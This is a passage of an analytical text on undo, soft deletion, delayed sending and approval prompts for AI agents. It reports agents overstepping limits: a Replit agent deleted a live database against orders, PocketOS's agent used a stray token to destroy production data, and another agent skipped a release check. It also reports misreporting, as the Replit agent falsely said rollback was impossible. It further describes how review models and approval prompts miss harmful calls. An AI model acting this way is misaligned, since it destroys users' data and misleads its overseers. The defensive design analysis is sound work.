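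Restoring the correct state may not help if the notes are wrong. In another household task, the agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It first picked up a hand towel, which filled its only hand, so attempts to pick up anything else returned "Nothing happens." The reviewer blamed the sink and the other objects. Early rollbacks left the agent still holding the towel, and the notes came to list the cloth as something it could not pick up. The fourth rollback emptied its hand, but the agent immediately picked up the towel again, and it ran out of steps after nine rollbacks.

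These conditions favoured snapshots because the researchers could reset the household and science environments and replay the earlier actions, and nobody else was changing anything in them. In an office, the method would need the separate record of outside effects as well as the notes.

### The Replit database

An agent can also discourage its user from restoring a working snapshot. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted data from the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

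The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. It said that it had destroyed every version of the data and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces the posts in which Lemkin described this and wrote that the agent was wrong and "the rollback did work".

Two more pieces of evidence support Lemkin's account. The Stack (2025) found that Replit's quick-start documentation listed database changes among the things a rollback would reverse. Masad said that backups existed, that users could restore a whole project with one click, and that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. Fortune writes that Lemkin recovered the data "manually", which probably means he started the rollback himself. The engineer Jack Vanlightly also writes that Lemkin went against the agent's advice and got the data back.

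Analytics India Magazine still reported the false claim that the deletion could not be reversed, and quoted Lemkin's early statement to that effect.

Lemkin and several headline writers called the agent's answer a lie, but Masad's explanation suggests that the model lacked the relevant documentation and produced a plausible answer. The public record doesn't show which is right, partly because, as The Stack points out, Lemkin did not publish the full sequence of prompts. Whatever the reason, a user who trusted the agent would have started rebuilding the database by hand, even though the snapshot existed and the restore worked.

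A snapshot is useful only if the user or the agent knows it exists. The runtime stores the snapshots, so it could give the agent a tool that lists them with the time and contents of each. The agent would then not have to rely on memory to say which snapshots exist, and the interface could show the user the same list directly.

Users may need to know what each snapshot covers as well as that it exists. After the incident, Replit began to separate development databases from live ones, which keeps an agent's experiments away from real data. According to the company's current documentation, checkpoints include the development database, but a rollback restores it only if the user selects an extra option. The live database needs a different procedure, and Replit's *Data recovery* gives customers on the Core plan seven days of history for it. Someone in Lemkin's position today who rolled back with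 the default settings would see the code restored but the data still missing, and might well conclude that the data could not be recovered.

Some products save nothing unless the user asks in advance. Hermes Agent now leaves checkpoints off by default. Nous Research, which makes the agent, explains in *Checkpoints and /rollback* that most users never use the rollback command and that the stored copies take up considerable space over time. Low use may mean that people seldom need the command or have never heard of it. In Tabnine's command-line agent, the restore command is available only when checkpointing is on, so a user who looks for it after a mistake may find neither the command nor a saved copy.

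## Trash bins, soft deletion and delayed sending

A trash bin keeps the original and delays its destruction, so unlike a checkpoint, it doesn't depend on the runtime having saved a copy before the mistake. Soft deletion does the same for data in a database or cloud service, and delayed sending holds an email before it goes out. The lasting effect hasn't happened yet, so nobody has to work out how to reverse it. The drawback is that in most of these designs, the effect becomes permanent when the waiting period ends, whether or not anyone has reviewed the action.

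### The bin belongs to the file manager

Apple's Lisa, an office computer released in 1983, had a wastebasket on its desktop. Birss (1984), in *The integrated software and user interface of Apple's Lisa*, explains that users could retrieve items from it, as they could from a real one. The Macintosh followed in 1984 with the Trash. In early versions, restarting the computer emptied the Trash, but from 1991 it kept its contents until the user chose to empty it. Microsoft introduced the Recycle Bin with Windows 95.

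When a user deletes a file in Windows, the file manager moves it to a hidden folder under a new name, so two deleted files called "plan" don't collide. A small second file records the original name and location so Windows can restore it.

The file manager is the program people use to browse and drag files. Other ways of deleting a file can skip the bin. Microsoft's *How to bypass the Recycle Bin when deleting files* gives two: holding Shift while pressing Delete, and typing the DEL command in a command prompt window. Files on another computer in the network skip the bin regardless of the method.

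Programs have to specify that a deleted file should go to the bin. Microsoft's reference page *SHFileOperationA function (shellapi.h)* says that this Windows function deletes a file permanently unless the program sets a flag that allows undo. Microsoft's *How can I get information about the items in the Recycle Bin?* (2011) advises programmers who want to delete files permanently to leave the flag off instead of purging the bin afterwards. The programmer therefore decides whether a deletion is recoverable, and the user may not know what the programmer chose.

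Agents often delete files with shell commands, which bypass the file manager. The usual command on Linux and macOS is `rm`, which dates from 1971 and doesn't move files to the bin. In the shared project, call 3 deletes a draft. If the agent used `rm`, the user couldn't recover the draft from the bin, as they could if someone had dragged it there.

### Soft deletion step by step

A cloud service can have the waiting period built in. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes how Railway, a company that hosts applications and their databases, does this. The example is the deletion of a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files.

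1. **Mark:** Railway writes a deletion date into the volume's record, 48 hours in the future.
2. **Notify:** It emails the administrators, who can still step in.
3. **Hide:** Code that looks for active volumes accepts only records without a deletion date, so it passes over this one.
4. **Wait:** A background process pauses until the 48 hours are up or someone sends it a signal.
5. **Restore or purge:** If someone cancels, Railway clears the date and restores the volume. Otherwise it disconnects the volume from any running services, destroys the data on the disk and cleans up the records.

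If the process hits an error, it clears the deletion date and reports the failure, so a fault before the purge leaves the data in place.

Waiting periods vary widely. Roboflow, a platform for training image-recognition models, keeps deleted projects in a trash folder for 30 days. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* lists deletion and restoration as actions available to both programs and people. Deleting a project immediately cancels any training in progress on it, so the delay protects the data but not everything that depended on it. Similarly, an application whose database has been hidden stops working until someone restores it, even if no data is lost.

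### What the waiting period costs

Soft-deleted data still takes up storage. *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* (Anonymous) describes a user who deleted a service on Railway and couldn't install a new copy because the old volume still counted towards the account's limit. The user asked for a way to force the deletion, and an agent that met the same obstacle during a task would have a reason to look for one too.

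Soft deletion hides personal data without erasing it, which can conflict with privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people, in many cases, require an organisation to erase their data without undue delay. The organisation therefore needs a command to purge a record early, and this command does the most damage if an agent uses it by mistake.

Restoring deleted items can also cause name conflicts. If a user deletes a project called "Spring", creates another with the same name and then restores the first, both projects have the same name. If the database requires unique names, the hidden project may prevent the user from creating the second. Railway's cleanup code renames any volume record it keeps.

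Every part of the program also has to account for hidden records. A programmer who forgets to filter out deleted customers in a new query may send them a newsletter. Users may also think a soft deletion has failed. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes telling Railway's tool to delete a volume. The tool reported success, but the volume still appeared in the list, so meirelon concluded that the deletion had failed and kept trying, making five attempts in all. Railway then explained that the volume was already in its 48-hour window. meirelon replied that a message such as "queued for deletion — retained for 48h" would have made this clear at the first attempt.

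An agent that checks its own work could easily draw the same conclusion and try a more forceful command. The result of a delete call should therefore include the state of the data and the time of the purge, so that the agent doesn't repeat the deletion or report that the data is permanently gone.

Restoring a service doesn't necessarily cancel the scheduled deletion of its data. In *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, egartei5 had accidentally deleted a database service, created it again and reattached the old volume. The website was working, but Railway was still due to purge the volume on 12 August. To cancel the purge, an administrator had to use a restoration link that Railway had emailed when it scheduled the deletion. Someone who checked only that the website was working would have missed the pending deletion and lost the database again.

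The user who posted *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* also tried and failed to recover data by reattaching a volume, and lost some development data. Railway again referred the user to the emailed link. An agent with the right access can delete a volume by itself, but restoring it this way requires someone who reads the administrators' email.

### Delayed sending

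Gmail's Undo Send applies the same idea to messages. Google tested it for years as an experimental feature before adding it to the standard web version in 2015, according to NDTV. When the user presses Send, Gmail shows "Message sent" with an Undo button but holds the message for a few seconds, during which pressing Undo stops it from being sent. Ask Leo!'s *How Does “Undo Send” Work?* therefore suggests "delay send" as a better name.

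Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* explains that Gmail users can choose a sending delay of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds. The default is five. The University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* warns its staff and students that they cannot recall an email after the delay ends.

Cancelling an email during the delay fully undoes the action, since no outsider has seen the message. After the delay, the sender can at best compensate for it, for example by sending a correction.

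Google describes the Undo button and the setting as parts of Gmail's interface. Agents that send mail another way, and their users, shouldn't rely on either. The runtime can easily add its own delay by holding the message in a queue before passing it to the mail service.

### The arithmetic of the window

A delay helps only if someone can complete the recovery before the purge or the sending:

*time to notice the mistake + time to find the action and reverse it < length of the window*

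Suppose a person sends an email, notices 8 seconds later that it went to the wrong team, and presses Undo 4 seconds after that. A 30-second delay is long enough to cancel the email, but Gmail's default of five seconds is not. Now suppose an agent sends the same email at 11 pm with a 30-second delay, and its user first looks at 7 am. By then it is far too late to cancel. The next table compares this delay with a 30-day trash bin, assuming the deleted item went to the bin.

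| | Person who reacts after 12 seconds | Agent acts at 11 pm, user reacts at 7 am |
|---|---|---|
| 30-second send delay | Cancelled with 18 seconds to spare | Too late by almost 8 hours |
| 30-day bin | Restored with almost 30 days to spare | Restored with 29 days and 16 hours to spare |

The send delay fails for overnight agent runs because its designers chose a length that suits a person still looking at the screen. If an agent sends messages throughout an eight-hour run, a user who returns at the end can cancel only those sent in the last 30 seconds, or about a thousandth of the run.

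The bin gives an absent user much more time, but the user still has to notice that the file is gone before it is purged. If an agent deletes a draft at 11 pm on 1 March and nobody looks for it until 9 am on 1 April, a 30-day bin will have purged it ten hours earlier. A 48-hour window that opens at 6 pm on a Friday closes at 6 pm on Sunday, before anyone is back in the office.

Some bins also have a size limit. When the Recycle Bin is full, Windows removes the oldest files in it to make room. If an agent deleted a draft and then sent several gigabytes of temporary files to the bin, Windows could remove the draft that same night, long before the user expected.

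A runtime could avoid much of this by starting the countdown when the user next opens the agent's work, instead of when the agent acts. The 30 seconds would then begin at 7 am, with the message on the screen. But the message would reach the team eight hours later than it could have, which is no use if it announces a meeting at 6 am. Long delays suit deletion better than communication, because keeping a deleted file a little longer usually does no harm.

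### PocketOS and the missing 48 hours

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and its backups with one call to Railway. Crane, the founder, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published the next day, that the deletion took nine seconds.

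The agent had been doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. Its login details didn't match, and it decided to fix this by deleting a volume. That required a token, a kind of password for programs. The agent found one that PocketOS had stored in an unrelated file for managing web addresses. The token also gave access to everything else in the Railway account, including the live database.

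When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what led to an action. But in Railway's response to the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that nobody had told the agent to delete a database.

Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours when people deleted them through its dashboard, but destroyed them immediately when programs deleted them through its API, a difference Abdelwahab confirms. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, well within the dashboard's 48-hour window. Had that window applied to the API, PocketOS would still have had an outage, but it could have ended as soon as someone clicked the restoration link.

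Railway had documented the gap in *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, which stated that a deletion would "permanently delete the volume and all its data". Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer lost a live database through the same API call. The customer, antjanlaban (2026), wrote in *Postgress volume lost* that they had meant to delete a faulty duplicate but picked the wrong volume. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions in the dashboard. The post describes the deletion as the customer's own mistake, so the missing delay was a risk for human users as well as agents.

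Railway's published code suggests how such a gap can arise. A function waits before deleting a volume only if the request asks for a delay and identifies both the user and the set of changes it belongs to. Otherwise, it deletes the volume at once. Abdelwahab doesn't say whether the agent's request took this path. Either way, it would be safer to delay by default and require a special request for immediate deletion.

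Crane and Railway describe the backups differently. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so they disappeared with it, and that the latest copy PocketOS could recover was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, the call set off further deletions that made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Railway recovered the data, but Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy it used. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's message of 27 April announcing the recovery.

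Under Waghmare and Sufi's classification, the deletion proved hard to recover from rather than irreversible. More than 30 hours afterward, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. PocketOS restored the three-month-old backup, but customers were arriving to pick up cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. Crane spent that Saturday helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. When the lost database was recovered, somebody presumably had to merge it with everything PocketOS and the rental companies had entered since the deletion. A restoration link would have avoided most of the rebuilding and merging.

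Railway then gave API deletions the same delay as dashboard deletions. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announces that volumes deleted through the API now stay recoverable for 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that Railway delays deleting the backups and plans to make each token's level of access clearer.

The two sides also disagree about tokens. Crane complained that every Railway token had full access, whereas Abdelwahab lists narrower ones for a single workspace or project. A project token would have limited the agent to one project, but neither kind of narrower token limits which operations the agent can perform. Crane wanted that limit too, so that a token created for web addresses couldn't delete anything.

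Abdelwahab writes that the new delay means "this issue can't happen moving forward", which is probably right for this particular call. But the delay only protects the volume as a whole. An agent can still connect to the database and delete every row without deleting the volume, and PocketOS would then depend on its backups again.

### Closing a tab in three browsers

What happened to volumes depended on the interface, but each interface behaved consistently. Closing a browser tab is less predictable. Many browsers can reopen a closed tab, which makes the list of closed tabs a sort of trash bin, but text typed into the page may not come back with it.

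Waghmare and Sufi tested this with two short drafts in a simple web form. They typed a draft, edited it, closed the tab and tried to get the text back, either by opening the address again or by restoring the closed tab. They used Chromium (the open-source basis of Google Chrome), Firefox and Safari, and five versions of the form:

- a plain text box that saved nothing
- a text box that saved to session storage, which normally belongs to one tab
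- a text box that saved every change to local storage, which the browser keeps after the tab closes
- a text box that had saved only the first edit to local storage
- a rich-text editor, which allows formatting, that saved nothing

In the table, "exact" means that the final text came back, "earlier" that only the first edit did, and "empty" that neither did.

| Version of the form | Open the address again, all three browsers | Restore the tab, Chromium and Firefox | Restore the tab, Safari |
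|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box | Empty | Exact | Empty |
| Session storage | Empty | Exact | Empty |
| Every change saved | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| First edit saved | Earlier | Exact | Earlier |
| Rich-text editor | Empty | Empty | Empty |

Both drafts gave the same result in every case, and repeating each test didn't change the results. Waghmare and Sufi controlled Chromium and Firefox with automation software but Safari through its desktop menus, so the differences between browsers may not come from the browsers alone. They also didn't test drafts that a website saves on its own server, as many email services and shared editors do.

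In Chromium and Firefox they also restarted the browser. With the same user profile, the form that saved every change returned the exact text, and the one that had saved the first edit returned that edit. The plain text box and the one using session storage came back empty. With a new, isolated profile, all four came back empty. A runtime may give an agent a fresh profile for each task to keep it away from the user's passwords. This is sensible for security, but it also discards whatever the browser had saved.

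Before closing a tab, a runtime would need to check how the page stores text, which browser it is running and how it would try to recover the text. The web form's own autosave worked on both routes in all three browsers, and nobody had to remember to restore the tab. For an agent that fills in long forms, saving the text elsewhere before closing the tab would be simpler than working out which row of the table applies.

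### Who can empty the bin

Trash bins, soft deletion and delayed sending have the advantage of working even if an agent doesn't save anything, choose a reversible method or report a mistake. The PocketOS agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, but it ran one anyway. A delay in Railway's API would have applied regardless of the agent's instructions or reasoning.

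This works only if the delay applies below the tool, at a level that the agent's call has to pass through:

| Where the delay applies | What can still get past it |
|---|---|
| In the file manager | Shell commands, and programs that don't ask for the bin |
| In the runtime's delete tool | A script that deletes files directly, or a token for the service itself |
| In the service | Commands that destroy the contents without deleting the container, and an early purge |

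miclchen, in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, proposes putting a layer of software between an agent and every outside service. The layer would turn emails into drafts and file deletions into moves to the trash. A person would then review them in batches, so the effect would wait for a decision instead of a deadline. The PocketOS case shows a weak point in this proposal. The layer protects nothing if the agent can find a token and call the service directly, so the agent's access has to run through the layer alone.

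The proposal also raises the problem of what to tell the agent. An agent told that a draft has gone out may send a follow-up to people who never received the first message. An agent told that the draft is pending has to plan for its possible rejection. miclchen considers both options workable but flawed. The second seems safer, because false information about the team's inboxes can affect every later step, while the agent can check whether a message is pending.

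Even when the service itself enforces a delay before permanent deletion, a command to purge early can bypass it. Roboflow's users can empty the trash immediately, and in Railway's simplified code a signal can end the wait and trigger permanent deletion. Such commands help users stay within storage limits and meet requests to erase personal data. But an agent that treats a full disk as an obstacle may also use them to free space, in which case the delay offers no protection.

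The remedy is to separate the permissions, so that an agent's token could allow it to delete and restore items, but only a person's account could purge them. Roboflow already lets administrators control who may move each type of item to the trash and who may restore it. The agent should also be unable to shorten the waiting period or remove the notice to administrators, since either would have much the same effect as a purge.

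With that separation in place, software can automatically mark, hide, keep and eventually purge an item. But a person, or something else that checks the agent's work, still has to detect a wrong deletion before the item is purged.

In the shared project, this arrangement would protect two of the five calls. The draft from call 3 would stay in the bin for 30 days, and the email from call 4 would wait in a queue until the user came back. Call 1, which overwrites 400 with 450, would not be protected. It deletes no file and sends no message, so neither the bin nor the queue would hold the old number.

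## Confirmation dialogs and approval prompts

If the spreadsheet had shown the prompt "Change the total from 400 to 450?" before call 1, someone who knew the right figure could have answered no. The old budget total would have stayed in place, with nothing to undo.

A confirmation dialog delays an action so that a person can compare it with what they intended. It doesn't require an inverse operation, a saved copy or a waiting period, so it can be used for emails and payments as well as edits. But a button press doesn't show whether the person made the comparison.

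### Confirming by habit

Researchers who study human error distinguish slips, in which someone has the right intention but does something else, from wrong intentions carried out as planned. A simple "Are you sure?" prompt can catch only slips. The employee who sent a false missile alert to phones across Hawaii in January 2018 reportedly believed the attack was real, and so would have answered yes.

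Even slips often get past confirmation dialogs. The psychologist Donald Norman classified slips by cause in *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983). One kind is the capture slip, in which a person absent-mindedly switches to a similar but more familiar sequence of actions. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) gives the example of someone who sets off for a new job and ends up halfway to the old workplace. Its other example is a user who closes a document and gives the usual answer to the dialog that appears, on the one occasion when that answer is wrong.

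A second confirmation question doesn't necessarily help. In the University of Alberta lecture slides *Human Error*, a user asks to remove a file called "masterpiece", answers yes to "are you sure?" and "really?", and says "oops" once the file is gone. The user confirms twice that they want to remove a file, but they may have chosen the wrong file.

In *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo* (A List Apart), the designer Aza Raskin argues that warnings fail mainly because of habit. After enough repetitions, people close a window and click OK in a single gesture, and notice their mistake only afterwards. According to Salon (2000), his father Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, had similarly observed that people grow so used to these boxes that they click OK even when they should click Cancel. The programmer David Platt, in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, compares the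 dialog to the boy who cried wolf and writes that he has never seen one make anybody stop.

Aza Raskin also rejects stronger warnings, arguing that a louder one only makes people hurry to dismiss it. The game Guild Wars makes players type a character's name before deleting the character, but he thinks this draws their attention to the typing and away from whether they want to delete it. He offers no measurements to support these claims.

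### Warning or undo

Aza Raskin proposes replacing warnings with undo, but some actions have no undo. One reader of his article had just deleted a phone contact by accident, with no warning and no way to undo it, and wrote that a warning would have been better than nothing.

Undo can also be too difficult to build. UXmatters' *"Are You Sure?" Versus Undo* (2020) describes a design that replaced dialogs with a question inside the list and blocked accidental double taps. Some users still deleted items they wanted to keep, so the next version used undo. But the column concedes that undo is hard to provide for databases and outside services, where agents do much of their work.

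Dix and colleagues argue that people who can undo almost everything explore more freely and take more risks. In Word 5.1, undo nearly always worked, but switching to or from the outline view disabled it. A user who relied on undo could lose text that a more careful user would not have deleted.

If every error does the same harm, an undo that works 99% of the time leaves users worse off than no undo only if it leads them to make more than a hundred times as many errors. The risk is greater when the actions that can't be undone are also the most harmful. For example, a user who has seen ten of an agent's file edits reversed without trouble may stop checking just before the agent sends an email.

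Dix and colleagues recommend asking for confirmation when undo itself is dangerous. In Word 6, for example, a user might accidentally undo 100 commands, then hit the space bar by mistake while trying to redo them. Typing the space clears the redo list, so the user can't recover the work. A dialog after a large undo could prevent this.

### What stronger confirmations achieve

Some designers keep confirmations but make them harder to pass. The business software company SAP advises an extra safeguard for objects that are too important for a simple confirmation, and recommends letting users delete such objects only one at a time.

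The best evidence on whether extra effort helps comes from hospitals, where doctors sometimes enter an order for the wrong patient. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, tested two kinds of confirmation in a randomised trial. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes the three groups:

- One group saw the patient's name, gender and age, and had to click once to verify them.
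- Another group had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open.
- The control group saw no confirmation.

Adelman and colleagues measured wrong-patient errors by counting orders that a doctor soon cancelled and then placed for a different patient. Requiring doctors to confirm the patient's identity with a single click reduced the odds of such an error by about 16%, and requiring them to type the patient's details reduced errors by 41%. The count leaves out errors that doctors didn't notice.

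Typed details also helped in *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016), which reports 35% fewer wrong-patient orders during an eight-week project. It cites a study by Green and colleagues in which these errors fell by 30% in the short term when doctors had to wait 2.5 seconds before closing the dialog.

These results count against Aza Raskin's view that typing achieves little more than an ordinary warning. This may be because a doctor has to think of a particular patient to enter the details, while a player can type a character's name without reconsidering the deletion. Still, more than half of the errors remained.

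Typing took 6.6 seconds per session in Adelman's trial, while *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports 6.2 seconds at first and 4.0 for doctors who knew the system. If one session in 1,000 contained an error, doctors would spend 110 minutes typing over 1,000 sessions to prevent 0.41 errors. That is about four and a half hours of their time for each error prevented, which may be worthwhile for a dangerous drug but not for renaming a folder.

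Information that is always visible avoids this drawback. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* reports fewer wrong-patient errors, across more than 2.5 million orders, when the patient's photograph appeared at the top of the record. The study did not assign photographs at random, so its evidence is weaker than the trial's. An agent runtime could similarly label a live database as live at all times instead of adding another question.

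### When a person approves the agent's call

An approval prompt is a confirmation that the runtime shows before it executes an agent's tool call. Unlike someone closing a document, the person answering the prompt did not choose the action and may not know why the agent proposed it.

Claude Code used to ask users to approve every file write and shell command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (spring 2026) put the approval rate at 93%, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put it at 97%.

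A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are inattentive, because most calls are harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, which suggests that they object when they have something substantial to judge.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment that tested attention directly. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with habituation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users.

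Developers' own accounts agree with this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading secrets, and 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review, at 70% against 43%. This link remained after adjusting for how much people used agents, which could matter because heavy users may both hear of more problems and answer more prompts.

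Even a user who pays attention may not get the information they need from the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a script called "setup.py", for example, looks routine whatever the script contains.

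*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information helps. In one scenario, a user wants to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and then asks to send it. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

Their 80 participants each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four designs:

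| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the combined effect seemed to help more than the log did, but the difference was small enough to be chance. For violations that depended on several linked steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each design.

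In one study, people who set permission rules in advance saw fewer prompts but stopped fewer out-of-scope actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. People who answered a prompt for every action approved 40.3% of those seven. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, then approved 66.8% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. Including the actions their rules blocked, this group stopped about 40% of out-of-scope actions, compared with 60% in the first group.

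They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. Yan's study doesn't establish why they then approved more, but the effectiveness of an "ask" rule depends on how the user answers.

Runtimes also shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as permission to stop asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. It suggests designing prompts to show whether the user could recover from the action. That would help people decide which requests to examine more closely, provided the runtime's information about recovery is correct.

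### When a second model approves it

In 2026, two large makers of coding agents moved much of this work to another model. OpenAI released Auto-review for its Codex agent in April. Anthropic made its similar system, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans from 14 August. In October, it announced that it would do the same in most Claude apps.

Anthropic's auto mode works as follows:

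1. Calls that change nothing go ahead, as do edits to files inside the project folder.
2. For most other calls, a fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the filter objects, the reviewing model considers the same call again, this time with step-by-step reasoning.
4. If the reviewer blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decisions go back to a person.

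The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Otherwise the agent could persuade the reviewer to approve an action, for example by claiming to own a file it is trying to delete. When Anthropic included the explanations and tool results, the reviewer did worse on tests of agents that exceed their instructions.

In the tests from spring 2026, the system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

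By August, auto mode was blocking 89.0% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to its testers. The testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked and rejected six of those it allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's system. The agent works inside a sandbox, a restricted area in which it needs no approval, and a separate model reviews requests to act outside it. Of 10,000 actions in an illustrative sample, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. In separate tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent had been overeager.

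Probably neither system would have helped with the shared project's budget. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without review, including a changed total, on the grounds that people can inspect them later. That works for code under version control but less well for a spreadsheet that nobody compares with its earlier version. Even a reviewer that checked the call could have identified 450 as an error only if it had access to the correct total of 400.

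### When the agent answers the question itself

Sometimes an agent confirms its own action without involving a person. When a tool returns the prompt "Are you sure?", the agent repeats the call with a field such as "confirm" set to yes. The tool cannot distinguish this from a person's approval.

The agent's answer is a weak check because it comes from the same model, with the same context and beliefs. An agent that changed the total because it believed 450 was correct will still believe that when asked to confirm the change. The agent also has a reason to say yes, because it was trained to finish its task. Trębacz and colleagues keep the reviewer separate because such an agent may treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a check blocked an agent's attempt to release software, and the agent repeated the command with an option that skipped the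 check.

An agent told to ask a person first can still ignore the instruction. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. To make the agent wait, the runtime or the outside service has to hold the call until an approval arrives from somewhere the agent can't control.

A tool's confirmation prompt can still be useful if it contains a fact the agent didn't know. The PocketOS agent later wrote that it had guessed its deletion would affect only the testing environment. "Are you sure?" would probably have changed nothing, but "this volume holds the live database" would have contradicted the guess.

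Making an agent type the item's name does little to make it reconsider, because copying a name takes almost no effort. But the name can help software catch mistakes. If the tool requires both a name and an identifier, it can refuse when the two don't match, such as when an agent that means to delete "staging" supplies the identifier of the live database.

### Five harmful calls in 1,000

Approval is harder because harmful calls are rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls and five of them are harmful. The next table applies the measured rates to that mix and gives the average result.

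| Who decides | Harmful calls stopped, of 5 | Harmful calls approved | Harmless calls stopped, of 995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, on average | 0.68 | 4.32 | Not reported |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | 0.25 | 4.75 | Not reported |
| Hossain's participants, short description | 2.25 | 2.75 | 83 |
| Hossain's participants, combined effect stated | 3.79 | 1.21 | 141 |
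| Anthropic's reviewing model, spring 2026 | 4.15 | 0.85 | 4 |

The rates come from tests with different kinds of harm, so only the large differences mean much. Hossain's participants could also stay alert more easily because half of their requests were unsafe. Someone who judged these 1,000 calls as those participants did when the combined effect was stated would refuse about 145, of which fewer than four would be harmful. After dozens of false alarms, most people would probably approve more readily. At 33.2 seconds each, the 1,000 decisions would also take more than nine hours.

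The model would stop only about eight calls, roughly half of them harmful. If the runtime passed those eight to a person, the person would have good reason to read each one. But people don't necessarily make better decisions when a higher share of the requests is harmful. In another group in Yan's study, a model handled eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants still approved those seven 46.1% of the time.

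### Asking only about what can't be undone

Another way to reduce prompts is to ask only when a call would be hard to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on recordings of agents doing simulated office and customer service tasks. They counted how often different rules would have stopped the agent in 1,209 harmless runs containing 8,761 calls.

A rule requiring approval before every write would have produced 1,895 prompts, and the paper's own gate, based on the reversibility classes, would have produced 1,904. The gate requires approval for every call that is not simply restorable. Once the agent has read any data, the gate also requires approval for calls that could send data out, unless the user has approved the destination. The two rules gave the same number of prompts in 1,196 of the runs. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent completed its task, only 119 would have finished without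 a prompt under the gate, and 118 under the simpler rule.

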